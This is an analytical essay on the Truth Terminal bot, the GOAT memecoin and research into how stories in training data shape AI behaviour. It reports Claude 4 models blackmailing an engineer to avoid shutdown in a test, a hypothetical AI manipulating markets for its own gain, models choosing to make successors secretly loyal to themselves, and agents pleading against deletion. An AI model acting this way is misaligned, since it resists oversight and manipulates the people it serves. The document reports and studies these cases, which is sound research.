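The bot's post foretold a new species that would fulfil some unspecified prophecies, but a token named after the species appeared instead. A token is a reasonable way to "manifest" an imaginary creature only if a name is enough. Because the post gave no test of success, other people were free to declare the prophecy fulfilled. The users who replied "Manifestation complete" also posted the address where readers could buy the coin.

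Two of the account's other statements are easier to check. In July it had told Andreessen that it planned to launch a cryptocurrency itself, but it did not launch GOAT. In mid-October it posted "i'm going to use this power to make you all rich", which could not come true for everyone. A memecoin earns no income, so any cash one trader takes out has to come from other traders.

GOAT therefore counts as a hyperstition only in a modest sense. An openly fictional story inspired people to create a memecoin named after it, and other people bought the coin. The prophesied creature did not appear, and people in general did not get rich.

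### A story about crypto

A sceptic can go further and say that the AI hardly mattered. The bot did not issue the coin, and there is no good evidence that it planned the episode or manipulated anyone. Ayrey coaxed it into producing strange jokes, strangers made a coin out of one of them, and other strangers sent the bot gifts. Memecoin traders would have done much the same with any joke that caught their attention. The billion-dollar figure was also largely a product of how the market calculates valuations.

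The traders' incentives support this account, since anyone who already held GOAT gained from new buyers and so had a reason to spread the story. Holders also tagged Truth Terminal constantly, as CoinDesk noted, and the bot began to take up their messages in its posts, so the traders and the bot influenced each other. Ayrey described the market to Agnew as one where "you find novelty, tokenize it, and speculate on it".

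GOAT's success is weak evidence that prophecies work, because people create so many coins that a few could succeed by chance. At 50,000 coins a day, people would create more than 18 million in a year. If each had a one-in-ten-million chance of reaching a billion-dollar valuation, about two would reach it, and admirers could find a prophecy behind either. A fair test would have to count the coins whose stories led nowhere, including most of the thousands made for this bot.

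As a rough comparison, Truth Terminal briefly endorsed another coin, Russell, on 21 October, and the coin's price rose 30% within hours. This suggests that traders responded to Truth Terminal's posts, but the increase was tiny compared with GOAT's, so an endorsement alone probably does not explain GOAT's rise.

The sceptical account explains why so much money was available for memecoins, but it is less good at explaining why so much of it went to GOAT. Blockworks suggested that GOAT seemed unusually authentic because buyers could tell themselves that AI agents had spent months preparing it. The same newsletter pointed out that this was only half true, since Ayrey approved the posts and had probably nudged the bot towards Andreessen. Still, the idea of an AI behind the joke was part of the coin's appeal. If Ayrey had posted the same lines under his own name, Hayes would not have heard about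 an AI with its own religion and might well have bought something else.

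## What does the case show about AI agents' influence on markets and culture?

Commentators disagree about how much the software itself contributed to GOAT's rise, and about whether the episode was a quirk of the memecoin market or an early example of a broader phenomenon.

### Ideas that recruit people

Ayrey thinks in terms of memes in the older sense, units of culture that pass from mind to mind and change on the way. "We don't have our memes. Our memes have us," he told Agnew. He also told Pirate Wires that if most new ideas are recombinations of existing ones, nothing can generate more of them than a language model. On this view, two models in conversation produce many variations, and the stickiest ones lead people to repeat them, draw them or issue coins named after them.

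Ayrey is right that strange text has become easy to produce. An unattended script can fill a website with thousands of conversations, and one of them may be odd enough to catch on. But the Goatse Gospel needed a lot of help from Ayrey. People also call ideas "contagious" after those ideas happened to spread.

Before GOAT, someone launched a token in honour of Fi, another AI account on X, but it did not take off, according to Lazar (2024) in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)*. A link to an AI account was therefore not enough to make a coin succeed. GOAT may have taken off because of the Goatse joke, Andreessen's fame or luck, but two cases are too few to tell which.

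### A small, strange economy

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, wrote two weeks after GOAT's launch that Truth Terminal was a "harbinger" of a weird economy of AI agents. Markets and laws developed around people, acting alone or in groups, and software agents have different strengths and weaknesses. Truth Terminal led Lazar to think that these agents could just as well be "countercultural edgelords", who shock people for attention, as the cold calculators economists might have expected.

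Lazar worried most about what happens when AI agents interact. GOAT took off partly because of an exchange between Fi and Truth Terminal, and partly because many bots on X look for popular memes and promote coins named after them. Lazar compared the likely results to "flash crashes", the minutes-long price collapses that followed the arrival of high-speed trading programs.

Lazar also gave a good reply to this reading, writing that the bot's rise was "definitely not about AIs acting wholly autonomously". Many people sent Truth Terminal messages to try to trick it into transferring its tokens, but only Ayrey could move them. The case therefore provides little evidence about how an agent would fare if it controlled the tokens itself.

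The political scientist Kevin Munger expects something more ordinary, that people will use such bots to get others to send money to the bots' owners. Most of the people who sent money in 2024, including Andreessen, knew what they were doing. But Munger's forecast requires only a character that people want to give money to, even if the bot isn't autonomous and nobody is deceived.

Fabian Stelzer, who makes art and software with AI, says that audiences suspend disbelief, as they do at the theatre. That describes Andreessen well, but perhaps not the traders. Lazar reports that GOAT's price plummeted when someone took a spelling mistake as proof that a human was writing the posts. Traders who were only playing along had no reason to sell, unless they thought that other holders believed the story. Some traders probably put money in because they literally believed in the AI, or because they guessed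 that others did. The price was swinging wildly that month, though, so the rumour may not have caused the whole fall.

### What a 30% rise can prove

The LessWrong reconstruction of the case is the most alarming account. It treats Truth Terminal as proof that AI can manipulate markets, and as a "warning shot", a small failure that points to a bigger one. Its evidence is GOAT and the 30% rise in Russell after the bot endorsed it. It also describes a hypothetical AI system that manages investments for a firm like BlackRock and runs a popular account, which it uses to push prices in its own favour.

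Nobody knows how Russell's price would have moved that afternoon without the post. Memecoins often move this much. GOAT's own valuation, for example, rose by more than half between 15 and 16 October. Singling out a coin that rose after an endorsement makes the problem worse. If a typical coin has a one-in-ten chance of rising 30% on any given afternoon, and an account endorses twenty coins, there is an 88% chance that at least one will appear to respond even if the endorsements do nothing. A proper test would take every coin the account named, record its price over the same number of hours, and compare it with similar coins the account ignored.

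The endorsement may well still have worked, because it takes little money to move the price of a small coin. In the simple trading pool described earlier, the price rises with the square of the dollars in the pool, so buyers can raise it 30% by adding only about 14% more dollars (the square root of 1.3 is 1.14). If the pool holds $100,000, that is $14,000, which a few excited followers could supply. The episode is a poor guide to the shares of a large company, where a purchase of that size would barely affect the price.

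"Manipulation" implies a plan, which a price chart cannot show. The evidence supports the narrower claim that an account with a devoted following can probably move the price of a thinly traded coin, whether a person or a program drafts its posts.

### Stories that become training data

Hyperstition can also work without traders or followers. People write stories about how AI systems behave, developers train new models on that text, and the models tend to behave like the AIs in the stories. Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies*, an entry in a directory of AI safety research, lists this loop as a separate research field with between one and ten full-time researchers. The harmful version is called "self-fulfilling misalignment", where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended.

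Truth Terminal, which preached a mock scripture from its own training text, is a miniature example.

Ayrey wants to use the loop deliberately. He told Agnew that "the memes we put out into the world today become tomorrow's souls", and proposed to "spam future data sets" with several trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process, not crypto coins) of varied, hopeful writing.

His research lab, Upward Spiral, began on a smaller scale. Its researchers prompt models to describe futures in which AI does not kill people or ruin the planet, and they keep the stories as training data. Customers could also build models from their own material. Ayrey's examples include an Indigenous group with its oral traditions and residents who want to look after their region's ecology. Under what he calls a "memetic theory of alignment", he would add so many benign models that a single bad actor could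 not spoil the whole system, whereas large labs try to control a few powerful ones.

The theory lets customers decide which values are good, and it does not explain why many weak models would restrain a strong one. Ayrey's evidence so far is that Truth Terminal, after talking to people in the lab's forum, often seems "sweet" and keeps offering him its memecoin money. This is an owner's impression of one model, and there is no copy without those conversations to compare it with.

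Aaron Silverbook spent a $5,000 grant on the project described in *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, which produced about a billion tokens of text. The first batch, released with *Silicon Morality Plays*, consisted of 5,000 AI-generated novels that retell well-known plots, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a helpful AI companion. The second batch told stories about angelic beings instead of trying to improve the image of AI, and the experimenters then told the model in a prompt that it was one of these beings. *Special Persona Training* describes the first results as "mildly positive".

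A billion tokens is a thousandth of a trillion, so Ayrey's target is a long way off. Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs* doubts that individual writers can matter much, because their work is a tiny share of the training data and a company's later training outweighs it. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* responds to readers who feared that the group's scenario of dangerous AI might help bring it about. It accepts that the effect exists but argues that it usually requires extremely prominent text and little or no later corrective training.

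### Testing the loop

Researchers can test this claim far better than a prophecy about a coin, because they can train the same model twice and change only the stories. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most writing about AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news reports and film plots, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

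The team then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with a choice between two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in one set of scenarios, and the team held back a second set to see whether any effect carried over.

| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, held-back questions |
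|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The hopeful stories had a large effect, even on questions they did not cover. The gloomy ones added six points on questions they matched and nothing elsewhere. After the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, the model trained on hopeful stories still did much better than the ordinary one, at 9% against 34% when the prompt also asked for good behaviour. Oddly, the model trained on gloomy stories also did better than the ordinary one.

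So the experiment supports Ayrey's hope more than the fear of a dark prophecy, but it has considerable limits. The models were small, the team trained each version once, and picking the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same documents on a stronger model, about the size of o4-mini. The researchers added about 340 million tokens of good or bad AI stories after the main training, then taught the model to reason through mathematics and code. On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the stories had the expected effect again, but it was smaller. In more realistic conversations, the versions trained on either kind of story behaved as well as or better than a version trained on neither. On agent tasks, the three versions did not differ significantly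 on average.

If stories about bad AIs can improve a model's behaviour, the model is doing more than copying the characters. OpenAI suggests that any text about the subject may make questions of good and bad conduct more prominent in the model, which later training can build on.

### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail?

Anthropic has made the boldest public claim for the loop. In an earlier test with a fictional company, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026).

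The research behind this statement, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), is more careful. It found that Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, with no practice in using tools. The researchers think that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on its earlier training and continued the prompt as if it were the opening of a dramatic story. This fits the result of a related test, in which the model misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

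When the team trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's "constitution", the principles it should follow, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. A much smaller set of chats, in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas, also reduced misconduct on similar tests, from 22% to about 1%. Good stories clearly helped, but that doesn't establish what caused the original behaviour, and no one has shown how much of it came from science fiction.

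### The last text counts most

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how easily later training undoes such lessons. They invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, and trained a large model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a fairness charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

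The team then changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favour profit over the charter and repeated the fine-tuning. The figure dropped to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so what it wrote about its principles did not reveal the change.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that a small amount of text can change a model's behavior when it comes at the end of training. The paper fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people, with no AIs in them. In 100 of these, a helpful character began to give subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which a user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. It picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled a helpful assistant, so Silverbook's nice robots may influence models less than nice human characters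 in helping roles, such as librarians.

These results help explain Truth Terminal, because stories have the most effect when they come last in training and are highly concentrated, as Ayrey's material was. The results are less encouraging for his plan to flood the internet. An outsider's hopeful text would enter training early, spread thinly among everything else, and the developer would decide what came after it. None of these experiments measured the effect of text that outsiders had posted across the web in the hope that a developer would collect it.

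### Who holds the money

Truth Terminal's wallet also raised legal questions. Lazar asked whether an agent that supports itself for years should still legally count as its operator's software, and whether someone could sue it for defamation. Ayrey's solution is the Truth Collective, which is meant to hold the bot's assets until AIs can own property. It appears to be the foundation with human custodians that he set up in January 2025.

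AI agents still need custodians. The closest thing to a legal change is a proposal in Delaware, reported by Fortune (2026) in July, for an "artificial intelligence company" whose daily business an AI agent would manage. The company could hold property, take on debts and go to court at the agent's direction. But the company, not the model, would own the property, and a person or an existing organisation would have to keep the company adequately funded. The state plans to test the idea under special supervision first.

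### Later agents

The AI-agent tokens that followed GOAT also rose and fell. People issued and traded them, so they add little to the evidence from GOAT about software acting alone.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, came closer to the crowd of interacting programs that Lazar had imagined. It grew out of OpenClaw, software that gives an agent access to everything on its user's computer. On 1 February 2026, Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, reported in *Into the mist* that tens of thousands of agents were on the site. Popular posts included advice on relating to Claude as a god, warnings about security holes and crypto scams. Clark called Moltbook the first "agent ecology" to combine such scale with the messiness of the real world.

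People set up these agents and could tell them what to post. Clark gives no figures for how many posts began with a human instruction, so the talk of Claude as a god may have been spontaneous, a prank by users or a mixture. The Infinite Backrooms, by contrast, had a known operator and starting prompt.

In September 2026, Munger's forecast came true. Tangermann (2026) reported in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* that the news site Futurism had received more than a dozen emails in six weeks from agents on a platform called iLands. The agents offered articles, fact-checking or the chance to "name any street on Earth", and many asked for $20. An agent named Yun, whose profile picture looked like a child, wrote that every action drained its "internal token budget", which made finding work "a survival mechanic".

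Truth Terminal's pleas not to be deleted were an accident of its training. On iLands, the threat of deletion seems to be part of the product, since someone had to write the rule that an agent's budget runs down. How much else the agents' creators dictated is unclear. The appeal was not working very well. According to Yun's email, its service had been on sale for 26 days without an order.
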